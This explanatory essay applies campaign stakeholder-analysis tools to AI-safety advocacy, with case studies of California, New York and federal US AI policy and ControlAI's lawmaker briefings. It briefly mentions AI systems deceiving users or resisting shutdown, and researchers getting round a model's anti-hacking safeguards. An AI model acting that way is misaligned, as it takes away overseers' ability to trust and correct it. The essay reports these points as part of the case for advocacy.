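# Stakeholder analysis for AI-safety advocacy: constituencies, allies, opponents and targets

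## How a campaign maps the people who matter

Stakeholder analysis means working out who has an interest in a decision, what each person wants, and how much each can influence the outcome. Company managers use it to plan projects, and policymakers to plan reforms. Campaigners use their own version, which starts with a demand and ends with a list of actions, each aimed at a particular person.

AI-safety campaigns want to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They fear, for example, that people will use AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, or that AI systems will pursue their own goals and nobody will be able to correct or shut them down. Many of these campaigns worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Their demands differ. Some want frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable models, such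 as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) to publish their safety plans. Some want licensing, which would require a company to get a government's permission to train or release a powerful model. Others want a treaty that binds states, or a pause, which is a halt to the development of more capable AI by one company, several companies or international agreement. Different people have the power to grant each of these demands, so two campaigns with the same members and fears may need different stakeholder maps.

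The mapping tools come from community organising, the civil rights movement and trade unions. *Strategy Charts & Power Maps* (2022), a user guide by Eric Dirnbach, a labour researcher and union activist in New York, uses the example of a vacant lot that neighbours want to turn into a park. Suppose the city owns the lot, a builder wants to buy it, and the mayor alone can decide what happens to it.

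### The strategy chart

Midwest Academy (2019), a US institute that trains progressive activists, publishes a one-page chart with five columns: goals; organisational considerations; constituents, allies and opponents; targets; and tactics. Other organisations have adapted it, including the Texas Politics Project in *A Guide to Developing Group Strategy for an Issue Campaign*. Organisers fill in the tactics column last. The American Lung Association in California (2013), which annotated the chart for tobacco-control campaigns, warns that a change in any other column will probably change the tactics.

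Under **goals**, organisers write their long-term goal, what they are trying to win now, and any smaller victory they need on the way. In the housing example in Midwest Academy's 2015 version of the chart, the long-term goal is affordable housing for all, the intermediate goal is a state housing trust fund, and the short-term goal is to get one legislator, "Rep. Smith", to vote yes. Organisers must also say what would count as a victory, and how it would improve people's lives, give them a sense of their own power and alter the relations of power. It is hard to show that AI-safety demands improve people's lives, because their main benefit is preventing a disaster, and nobody can point afterwards to a disaster that didn't happen. The Lung Association also tells organisers to write down every provision of the proposed policy, because each one can win or lose supporters.

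In the column for **organisational considerations**, the group lists the money, staff, facilities and reputation it can put into the campaign. It also lists how many new members and leaders it wants to gain, how much money it wants to raise, and which internal problems could make the campaign fail. Midwest Academy wants numbers in this column. Dirnbach reports that its trainers believe an organisation should come out of a campaign stronger even if it loses the issue.

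Under **constituents, allies and opponents**, organisers first ask whose problem it is. They then ask what groups those people are already organised into, what they would gain by winning, what risks they run by joining in, and what power they have over the target. For opponents, organisers ask what these groups would lose if the campaign won, what they will do or spend to prevent it, how strong they are, and how they are organised. In the 2015 version, organisers also ask whether the campaign can neutralise or divide any opponents.

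Under **targets**, organisers write down who has the power to give them what they want, and what power the organisers have over that person. If they have too little, they look for someone else who has power over the target and ask what power they have over that second person.

The **tactics** column lists what each group of constituents can best do to make each target feel its power. Midwest Academy's examples include media events, public hearings, lawsuits, strikes and elections. A tactic must suit its context, make sense to the members and rest on a specific form of power, such as votes or consumer spending. The Lung Association's version excludes fact sheets, educational billboards and coalition meetings, because it defines tactics as things that people do to a target. Midwest Academy's 2015 chart has a separate heading for public education and organisation building within the tactics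 column. The narrower definition is more helpful for planning, because a group that uses it won't count a leaflet as pressure.

Most of the work is distinguishing the kinds of people involved. Constituents and allies both want the park, but constituents are the people whose problem the campaign addresses, and whom it organises and speaks for. Here, they are the residents who live around the lot. A cycling club across town that backs the park for its own reasons is an ally. The Lung Association instead distinguishes the two by activity. It defines constituents as the active or potentially active members of a coalition, who should live in the area concerned, and allies as those who support the campaign but will not join it. For AI, it is not obvious whose problem the campaign addresses, because a catastrophe could strike everybody, and a campaign cannot organise everybody. Training for Change's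 *Spectrum of Allies*, a guide for workshop leaders, tells them to break up any group as large as "the public".

In a residents' campaign to turn city land into a park, a builder who would lose a site is an opponent. The mayor is the primary target, the person with the power to grant the demand. The builder may be louder and richer but lacks that power. A secondary target is someone over whom the campaign has power and who has power over the primary target. A state senator who needs the neighbourhood's votes and whose endorsement the mayor wants would qualify. A newspaper owner the mayor fears would not qualify if the residents had no way to influence the owner. Midwest Academy notes that most campaigns do without a secondary target.

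The firmest rule is that a target is always a named person, never an institution or an elected body, because a mayor, unlike "the city", has a seat to lose and a reputation to protect. A campaign can have several targets, but Midwest Academy's *Direct Action Organizing Strategy Chart* (2019) calls for a separate chart for each, because the campaign's power over each of them differs. If a council were deciding on a park, the organisers would have to name individual members. The Lung Association would have them list only the strong supporters and the swing votes, leaving out members who clearly oppose the measure.

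A campaign should ask who can grant its demand before asking who dislikes it. Dirnbach argues that time spent on active opponents is wasted because they usually cannot grant the demand, and that a campaign should study them mainly to prepare its response. This holds for the builder, and for a hostile council member as long as the others make a majority, but not where one hostile person decides alone. Midwest Academy's definition of strategy, which Dirnbach quotes, concerns making an official do what "he or she does not otherwise wish to do", which presupposes a target who starts out unwilling. In AI campaigns, whether someone is an opponent or a target can depend on the demand. The head of a frontier AI company can be an opponent of a licensing bill but the primary target when the demand is that the company publish a safety plan.

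Training for Change also has a category, the "villain", for a person whom no amount of leverage would move. A campaign presents the villain as a contrast to make other people choose a side, but does not target the villain.

### The spectrum of allies and the power map

A list of allies and opponents leaves out degree. The spectrum of allies puts it in, by placing groups on a line from active support through neutrality to active opposition. George Lakey and Martin Oppenheimer devised it while writing a manual for direct action during the civil rights movement, and Lakey describes its use in Waging Nonviolence's *Know your allies, your opponents and everyone in between* (2012). A facilitator draws half a circle, with the campaign at the left end and its most extreme opponents at the right, and cuts it into wedges like a pie. Beautiful Trouble's *Spectrum of allies*, part of a collection of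 methods for activists, has five:

- active allies, who agree and are already working alongside the campaign;
- passive allies, who agree but are doing nothing about it yet;
- neutrals, who are unengaged or uninformed;
- passive opponents, who disagree but are not trying to stop the campaign;
- active opponents, who organise against it.

Participants then write groups into the wedges for one issue at a time because, as Lakey explains, a religious body may be a fierce opponent on reproductive rights but belong in a different wedge on immigrants' rights. A group that seems to belong in two wedges is too broad. In Training for Change's example, "churches" might become the progressive pastors of downtown churches, who are passive allies, and the people who write newsletters for conservative megachurches, who are active opponents. Training for Change also advises placing groups by what they have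 done, not by what organisers assume about them.

A campaign uses the exercise to choose a wedge and design an action that will move the people in it one step. It does not have to convert the hardliners. According to Training for Change, a campaign can win even if the groups nearest the opponents harden against it, provided that enough of society moves the other way. Lakey thinks campaigns often stall because they attend only to their closest friends and worst enemies while the opponents pull sympathetic groups back to neutral.

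Beautiful Trouble uses the Freedom Summer of 1964 as its model. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a leading civil rights organisation in the American South, saw that many white students in the North already sympathised with it and needed an invitation more than an argument. Busloads of them went south to help register voters, saw the violence against Black southerners who tried to vote, and wrote home about it. Their families, who had been neutral, became passive allies, and in the autumn the students organised their own campuses. The example illustrates the mechanism well but is weaker as evidence, because trainers picked out a success afterwards and it does not show how much of the movement's progress came from those families.

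Lakey also reports a failure at the 2000 Republican National Convention in Philadelphia. Before the convention, a recent case of police brutality had won protesters the sympathy of much of the city. Thousands of activists arrived, planning collapsed, and by the end people in almost every wedge preferred the police to the protesters. In a later workshop in Jakarta, Indonesian students who had helped bring down the Suharto dictatorship in 1998 wanted to use violence against the government then in power. Lakey asked them to fill in a spectrum and consider how people in each wedge would react. Group after group concluded that they could win only without violence.

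The power map adds a measure of power, which the spectrum lacks. Organisers draw a grid with agreement and disagreement along the horizontal axis and influence over the decision on the vertical axis, then place each person or group on it. They add arrows to show who can influence whom, which is one way to find a secondary target. Dirnbach urges organisers to be especially honest about the power of their friends, which they tend to overrate. A powerful neutral party may deserve more of a campaign's time than a devoted ally with no power.

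Dirnbach points out that the grid still has no axis for how much a group will actually do. Suppose the Catholic diocese favours the park and has influence with the mayor, but has other priorities and will only sign one letter. The tenants' association has a fraction of that influence but will send sixty people to knock on doors every weekend until the election. The diocese looks like the greater asset on the map, but the tenants' association may well be more useful in practice. Judging groups by their past actions, as Training for Change recommends, would catch some of these cases, but not an ally that nobody has yet asked to do anything difficult.

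### Concession cost and disruption cost

An organiser can use all of these tools and still not know how much pressure is enough. To work this out, the union organiser and scholar Jane McAlevey compares two costs in *No Shortcuts* (2016). The concession cost is what the target would lose by granting the demand, and the disruption cost is what the campaign can make the target lose by refusing. McAlevey argues that organisers can and must estimate the concession cost before choosing a strategy, because otherwise they don't know what the strategy has to achieve. In Dirnbach's wording of the rule, the disruption must be of the same magnitude as the concession.

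An employer facing a strike can compare the costs of conceding and refusing in money. For an elected mayor, votes are a better unit. Suppose organisers want the city to turn a lot it owns into a park instead of selling it to a builder. They estimate that agreeing would lose the mayor 600 votes at the next election: 300 because the builder would fund a challenger, 200 because the city would repair fewer streets without the sale money, and 100 from drivers who now park on the lot. The campaign might first plan a rally and a petition with 1,000 signatures. If one signer in ten would stop supporting the mayor over the park, refusing would lose 100 votes, far fewer than agreeing would, so the mayor would refuse.

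The organisers can then try to increase the number of votes the mayor would lose by refusing. Through the tenants' association, the parish and the school, they collect pledges from 2,500 residents to vote on this issue. Pledges are firmer than signatures, so suppose that three in ten would hold. The mayor would then lose 750 votes by refusing. The organisers can instead reduce the number of votes the mayor would lose by conceding. If their proposal includes a different site for the builder, the votes the builder could take from the mayor might fall from 300 to 50, and the total lost by conceding to 350. About 1,200 pledges would then be enough, where the original proposal needed more than 2,000.

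| Plan | Votes lost by granting the park | Votes lost by refusing | Mayor's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally and petition, 1,000 signatures | 600 | 100 | Refuse |
| 2,500 pledges | 600 | 750 | Grant |
| Another site for the builder, 1,200 pledges | 350 | 360 | Grant, narrowly |

All of these figures are invented, and real organisers would be guessing at most of theirs. A small change can also reverse the result. If two pledges in ten held instead of three, 2,500 pledges would lose the mayor only 500 votes, and the answer would go back to no. The mayor would also be deciding on their own estimate, not the campaign's. The arithmetic can still rule out some tactics, because no plausible error turns the rally and the petition into 600 votes. Dirnbach mentions another kind of pressure, in which residents occupy the lot, build the park themselves and defend it, creating a crisis that officials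 can end by making the park legal. That might quickly make refusal more damaging for officials, but it might also push some neutral groups towards the builder, so an organiser would want to check it against the spectrum first.

McAlevey thought a campaign should decide how to recruit based on the concession cost, meaning how much its target would lose by giving in. Mobilising means turning out people who already care, while organising means winning over people who do not, through the "organic leaders" whom others in a workplace or congregation already follow. Joel Dignam writes in his review of *No Shortcuts* that mobilising may be enough when the concession cost is low, but that when it is high a campaign needs a committed majority of a "bounded constituency", such as all the workers in one hospital. McAlevey also had organisers begin with a power-structure analysis. According to Rutgers'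 *How Jane McAlevey Transformed Labor Movement*, this identifies who has the power to change an issue, who is not always the most obvious target. The method works best against an employer, since the workforce is clearly bounded and can cut off the employer's income. Dirnbach thinks a neighbourhood facing a local official can count as bounded too. A campaign for a national AI law or a treaty has no bounded constituency and would have to find or build one.

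Joseph Luders (2010), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, used these two costs to explain how local civil rights struggles won concessions when most white southerners were hostile. Luders argues that the great majority of southern whites preferred segregation but few gained much from it, so most had little to lose by giving way. Fierce resistance came from interests for which the concession cost was high and the disruption cost low. In most places no broad and lasting organisation against the movement developed. This is a reason to map opponents more by what they stand to lose than by how strongly they say they object. In a companion chapter, *Local Struggles*, Luders adds that targets also weigh what third parties are likely to do, so the mayor watches the builder and the diocese as well as the residents. Some other sociologists doubt that protest matters much, because they think its costs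 to a target are trivial beside everything else the target has to consider.

### What scholars added

Academic stakeholder analysis developed largely among the people whom campaigns put under pressure. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), a book for managers, defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect an organisation's objectives or is affected by their pursuit. This definition covers far more people than the strategy chart does, including those who suffer from a decision and have no power over it.

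Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood (1997) asked which stakeholders managers heed. They proposed that managers give a stakeholder more priority the more they see it as having three attributes: power to influence the organisation, a legitimate claim, and urgency. Later scholars have disputed whether urgency helps identify who is a stakeholder. Campaigners can use the model to anticipate how an organisation they want to influence might rank them. A group with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power can expect a polite hearing, but less priority than a group that also has power. Of the three attributes, the Midwest Academy chart emphasises power most.

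Policy analysts were already using stakeholder analysis when Ruairí Brugha and Zsuzsa Varvasovszky reviewed it in the journal *Health Policy and Planning*. Their review, *Stakeholder Analysis* (2000), describes an analysis as a cross-section of a changing picture, which soon loses its value for prediction and should be combined with other methods. In a companion guide, *A stakeholder analysis* (2000), they advise analysts to revise earlier judgements as new information comes in, and to apply the results cautiously because they contain biases and uncertainties. Filling in a stakeholder chart only once, at the launch of a campaign, goes against the advice in both papers.

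### Whether charts help campaigns win

Nobody seems to know how often groups win when they follow a planning process of this kind. Dirnbach wrote in 2022 that it would be interesting to see research on this and asked readers to send any they knew of, but no study appears to have answered the question since. Health planners have written more about stakeholder analysis than campaigners have, but their work does not answer it either. According to guidelines distributed by NCCMT, a Canadian public-health centre, a policy is "more likely to succeed" when stakeholder analysis and other tools guide it. That claim is about officials who use several tools at once to carry out their own programmes. *Stakeholder analysis in health innovation planning processes* (2020), a systematic scoping review, examined how planners apply the method, rather than whether their plans worked, and produced a guideline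 for reporting it.

The nearest thing to evidence from campaigns is Lakey's observation that failed campaigns in the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of historical cases, often attracted few allies and even alienated those they had. This supports the idea that allies matter, although a campaign that is already losing for other reasons will also lose allies. It doesn't show whether drawing a diagram helps a campaign win them.

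A fair test of the chart would be hard to run. Groups that spend a week planning probably also have more staff, more money and more experienced leaders, so a simple comparison of win rates would mix the effects of those advantages with any effect of the chart. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as using it. Most of the organisers Dirnbach has talked to use some version of these tools but rarely work through all of them, and Dirnbach does not recall ever doing so on a campaign.

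## Who can grant what AI-safety campaigns ask for

The head of a frontier AI company can publish a safety plan without anyone else's permission. Most other AI-safety demands need several people to agree in turn. Political scientists call each stage where someone can block a proposal a veto point. The table lists the main veto points for four demands in the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, and the people who can influence whoever decides at each one.

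| Demand | Who can grant it | Who can block it | Whom the decider listens to |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law, such as a duty to publish safety plans | The governor, by signing a bill that the legislature has passed | Committee chairs and leaders of either chamber; the governor, by veto; courts; Congress, by overriding state laws | Donors, lobbyists with personal ties, the state's members of Congress, expert advisers |
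| Federal law, such as licensing | The president, by signing a bill that both chambers have passed | Committee chairs; the leaders of the House and Senate; 41 senators who refuse to end debate; the president, by veto; courts | Party leaders, White House advisers, company chiefs, donors |
| Executive action, such as testing before release | The president, by order, or a cabinet secretary using powers that Congress has already granted | The president; courts | Company chiefs, security agencies, current and former advisers |
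| International pause | Heads of government, above all of the United States and China | Either of those two; 34 US senators, if the agreement is a treaty | The ministers who run the talks, security officials; in China's case outsiders know much less |

The last column is the hardest to fill in because it depends on who holds the office. Two California bills and one New York bill passed their legislatures, and in each case the governor determined what became law.

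### SB 1047 and the governor's month

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to be able to turn their models off and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm.

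Three organisations sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a group founded by teenagers, were worried about AI's dangers, while Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit, wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. The bill combined the two sets of requests, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an openly partisan account based on anonymous supporters.

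The Senate first passed the bill 32–1, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) records. In August, 48 of the Assembly's 80 members voted for it, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it. In a poll worded jointly by supporters and opponents, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

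Governor Gavin Newsom then had a month to sign or veto it. Industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood figures lobbied his office heavily, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. The opponents seem to have been better connected. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in the AI policy publication Transformer, names Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired as a lobbyist, and Ron Conway, an investor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic who reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill. Conway had given $200,000 to help defeat the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, according to Astral Codex Ten. Several Democrats from the San Francisco area also opposed the bill, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the city's mayor, London Breed. Representative Zoe Lofgren lobbied lawmakers personally, as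 SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

The bill's supporters knew the decision was now Newsom's, and more than 4,000 called the governor's office in September. More than 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. California has about 22 million registered voters, so even if every signer lived there, the petition represented about one voter in 3,000. Like the rally and petition in the vacant-lot example, it gave the decider little reason to fear refusing.

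Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used for high-risk purposes. Astral Codex Ten's sources found this objection hard to believe. Opponents had wanted guarantees that the bill would exempt small models, and supporters had gladly given them, so almost nobody was asking for a law that covered smaller models.

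The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill died. In the Assembly, two-thirds is 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. If a stakeholder map had included only the legislature, the campaign would have appeared to have won on 28 August. Adding the governor would have shown the danger, but the campaign would still have needed power over Newsom or someone he owed a favour.

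### What Wiener gave up in SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. Fortune (2024) reported that he sought help with new safeguards from Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher with her own start-up who had vocally opposed the bill. The working group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report's recommendations into law, so Newsom had helped shape the proposal before it reached his desk.

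Where SB 1047 would have made companies take precautions, SB 53 mainly makes them disclose the precautions they take, without prescribing any particular standard (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The bill also gives legal protection to employees who report such risks, and it keeps the public computing cluster from SB 1047.

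Wiener gave up more while SB 53 was going through the legislature. The committee lists the changes as responses to opponents' concerns, among them:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The annual revenue above which a company faces the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.
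- Contractors lost the protection for whistleblowers.
- Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, though they must send the state confidential summaries.

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, joined by a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Unions, civil society groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the state chamber of commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. Every opponent on the committee's list was a business association. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

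Newsom had objected to the first bill for picking out models by cost and computing power, yet SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. That objection alone cannot explain why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second. SB 53 also imposed much lighter duties, and Newsom's own experts had supplied its principles. In McAlevey's terms, Wiener had lowered the concession cost, much as the neighbours did by finding the builder another site. Newsom's signature does not show whether he trusted the experts' report or wanted to spare powerful friends, since either motive would have led him to sign.

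### Bargaining in New York

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores led work on the RAISE Act, another bill to make frontier AI companies more open about safety. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, counts the bill among its victories. The technology industry fiercely opposed it, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties, which brought the law closer to California's, as reported in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, then publicly supported the final law but still spent money to defeat Bores in a congressional primary. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with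 candidates.

New York's governors often negotiate over a bill after it passes and sign it once legislators promise to amend it. A campaign there therefore has to keep defending each provision in private talks after the final vote. Newsom could not negotiate this way over SB 1047 because the legislature had finished its session, so he could only accept or reject the whole bill. CNBC does not identify who persuaded Hochul. SB 53 probably made Hochul's position easier to defend, because it was a compromise that another large Democratic state had already adopted and that the companies would have to follow anyway.

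Illinois went further than California in 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires third-party audits, which Wiener had given up in California, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, according to an NBC Chicago report that Encode republished. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, so a campaign relying on its list of opponents from that year would have misclassified the company.

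### Congress

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same matter, which is called preemption. Republicans have tried several times to preempt state AI laws and have failed. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, said members of both parties disapprove of preempting state laws without replacing them.

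A federal bill has more veto points than a state one. The chair of a committee can decline to give it a hearing, and the leaders of each chamber can keep it off the floor. In the Senate, 41 members can block most bills by refusing to end debate. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers. These veto points make a federal licensing law hard to win, but they help AI-safety groups stop preemption, because a refusal at any one stage is enough to block it.

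Campaigners also have more possible targets when they want to block a bill. In 2026 Encode and five other organisations asked Massachusetts voters to sign a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat negotiating with House Republicans over a federal AI bill, not to cosponsor preemption. The petition had more than 3,800 signatures when they announced the campaign. Trahan could not pass or kill such a bill alone, but a Democratic cosponsor would have made it easier for Republicans to present it as bipartisan, and the organisers could find voters in Trahan's district.

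### An executive order and three callers

In June 2026 the federal government made two decisions about frontier models without a legislative vote. The first was an executive order, which in a May draft would have created a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to a new model up to 90 days before release. President Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

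Since the previous evening, Trump had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China, and one source said the president "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that the callers' campaign worked because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff who wanted AI development to move fast.

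Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the order, and OpenAI supported it. Days earlier, more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, had asked for a stronger measure that would have the government vet all AI models before release. The campaign group Humans First led their letter. Many of these people would rank high on a power map because they belong to the president's own coalition, but Sacks needed no coalition to reach the president by phone on the morning of the signing.

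Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. It is unclear why he changed his mind, but the period of government access had shrunk to 30 days, less than some in the industry had expected (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks*).

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), moves part of the decision to officials whom few campaigners would have included in a stakeholder map. The Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of the federal cybersecurity agency were to design the voluntary framework within 60 days, after consulting several White House advisers. The NSA director alone decides, after consulting others, which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute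 thought that giving officials so much discretion set a dangerous precedent, because the government could use it against companies it is fighting with.

The order also limits what these officials can give a campaign. They measure only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a group worried about biological weapons would have to ask the president or Congress to widen the test. The order disclaims any power to require a licence. An article in Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing requirement without existing authority or a new act of Congress, and that the courts would have blocked the attempt.

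### How Anthropic's two models came off the market

The second decision took less than two days from the first phone call. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested he tell Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

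The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department controls exports. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, and some of its own staff were foreign, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

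People involved disagree about why this happened. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials imposed the control reluctantly. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Some observers suspected revenge. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using them.

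Revenge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI had no such quarrel, but later that month it confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Jassy's call may not have been decisive either, since the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to the Washington Post.

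Several people could thus have influenced Lutnick's decision. Bessent had led the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system, and had already called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. That makes bank executives and security officials plausible routes to Bessent. Company chiefs were demonstrably a route. No advocacy group plays a part in the accounts by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan. A campaign has little direct power over a cabinet secretary, who faces no voters and can be removed only by the president or through impeachment, but it could still supply evidence. The decisive document was a technical report, and an independent laboratory could have produced a similar one, although officials might not have taken its call as quickly as Amazon's. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's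 response was far out of proportion to the report's contents.

Jassy would also have been easy to misplace on a stakeholder map. He told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern, even though Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Luders's work on civil rights suggests placing people by what they stand to lose, and that investment would put Jassy among Anthropic's protectors. But Amazon also runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, whose customers would suffer from AI-assisted attacks. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected the government to ban the models.

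Whether this gave safety campaigners what they want depends on what they asked for. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and an article by the left-leaning Center for American Progress both describe the result as licensing in practice. The White House denies that it oversees all new models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what a company must do to pass. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair rules. A campaign that wants such a law still needs Congress to pass it.

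An official who can grant a request alone can also revoke it. Lutnick withdrew the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to steps that included proactively looking for and dealing with security risks, DW reported. Trump repealed many of President Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office. SB 53 is slower to undo because that would take another bill, a court ruling or preemption by Congress.

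### A pause between governments

An international pause needs the agreement of the leaders of every country that could otherwise carry on alone. At present that means above all Trump and Xi Jinping, because American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable models. Either of them can prevent a pause by refusing, and each has reason to refuse unless he is confident that the other side would comply. If the agreement were a treaty, two-thirds of the US Senate would also have to approve it. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can leave them more easily.

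The two leaders have discussed AI safety, though nothing close to a pause. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Bessent described a narrower aim of agreeing on ways to keep the most powerful models from non-state groups. He also said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. An official who holds that view would see a pause as giving up the advantage that made the talks possible, unless the terms preserved it.

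Bessent appears in three of these decisions. He supported the executive order, took Jassy's call, and spoke publicly about the talks with China. For an American campaign that wants a pause, the Treasury Secretary may be more useful to reach than most members of Congress. These events don't reveal a comparable figure on the Chinese side. American voters have no leverage over Xi, so a campaign based in the United States would need partners with access in Beijing, such as scientists whom Chinese officials already consult. Senator Bernie Sanders tried a version of this in April 2026 by bringing American and Chinese researchers together to call for international coordination on AI safety.

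## The view that lawmakers should be briefed one by one

Very few people have the power to ban superintelligence, and most campaigners cannot get a meeting with any of them. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants such a ban, puts much of its effort into ordinary lawmakers instead. It believes that most lawmakers have never had the danger explained to them, so a campaign should meet each one, make the case and ask for a public commitment. The group has pursued this furthest in the United Kingdom, where it began with no contacts in Parliament.

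### The awareness gap

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reasons backwards from the outcome the group wants, a coalition of countries that prohibits superintelligence and enforces the ban with inspections and sanctions, as countries do with nuclear weapons. Miotti argues that governments will accept this burden only if the people running them are convinced of the danger and stay convinced when circumstances change. Miotti thinks hardly any of them have heard the case, so explaining it has to come before any policy.

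Leticia García Martínez, the ControlAI adviser who has led many of the UK briefings, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a UK parliamentarian often has two to five staff, who must cover local problems as well as every bill before Parliament. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. García Martínez also quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met at least five congressional offices in one month that did not know existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. By that advocate's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024.

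The group asks for a public stance because it wants what it calls common knowledge, where lawmakers know about the risk and know that their colleagues do too. A privately worried lawmaker may say nothing for fear of looking eccentric. A published list of supporters from several parties makes it safer to speak.

### From a cold email to a bill

An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author describes the method as a funnel:

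1. Staff contact parliamentarians who have never heard of them.
2. Those who agree to meet get a briefing, usually from two people.
3. The staff ask them to sign a statement.
4. Signers speak publicly, for example in an article or a debate.
5. Some of them take parliamentary action, such as tabling an amendment or a bill.

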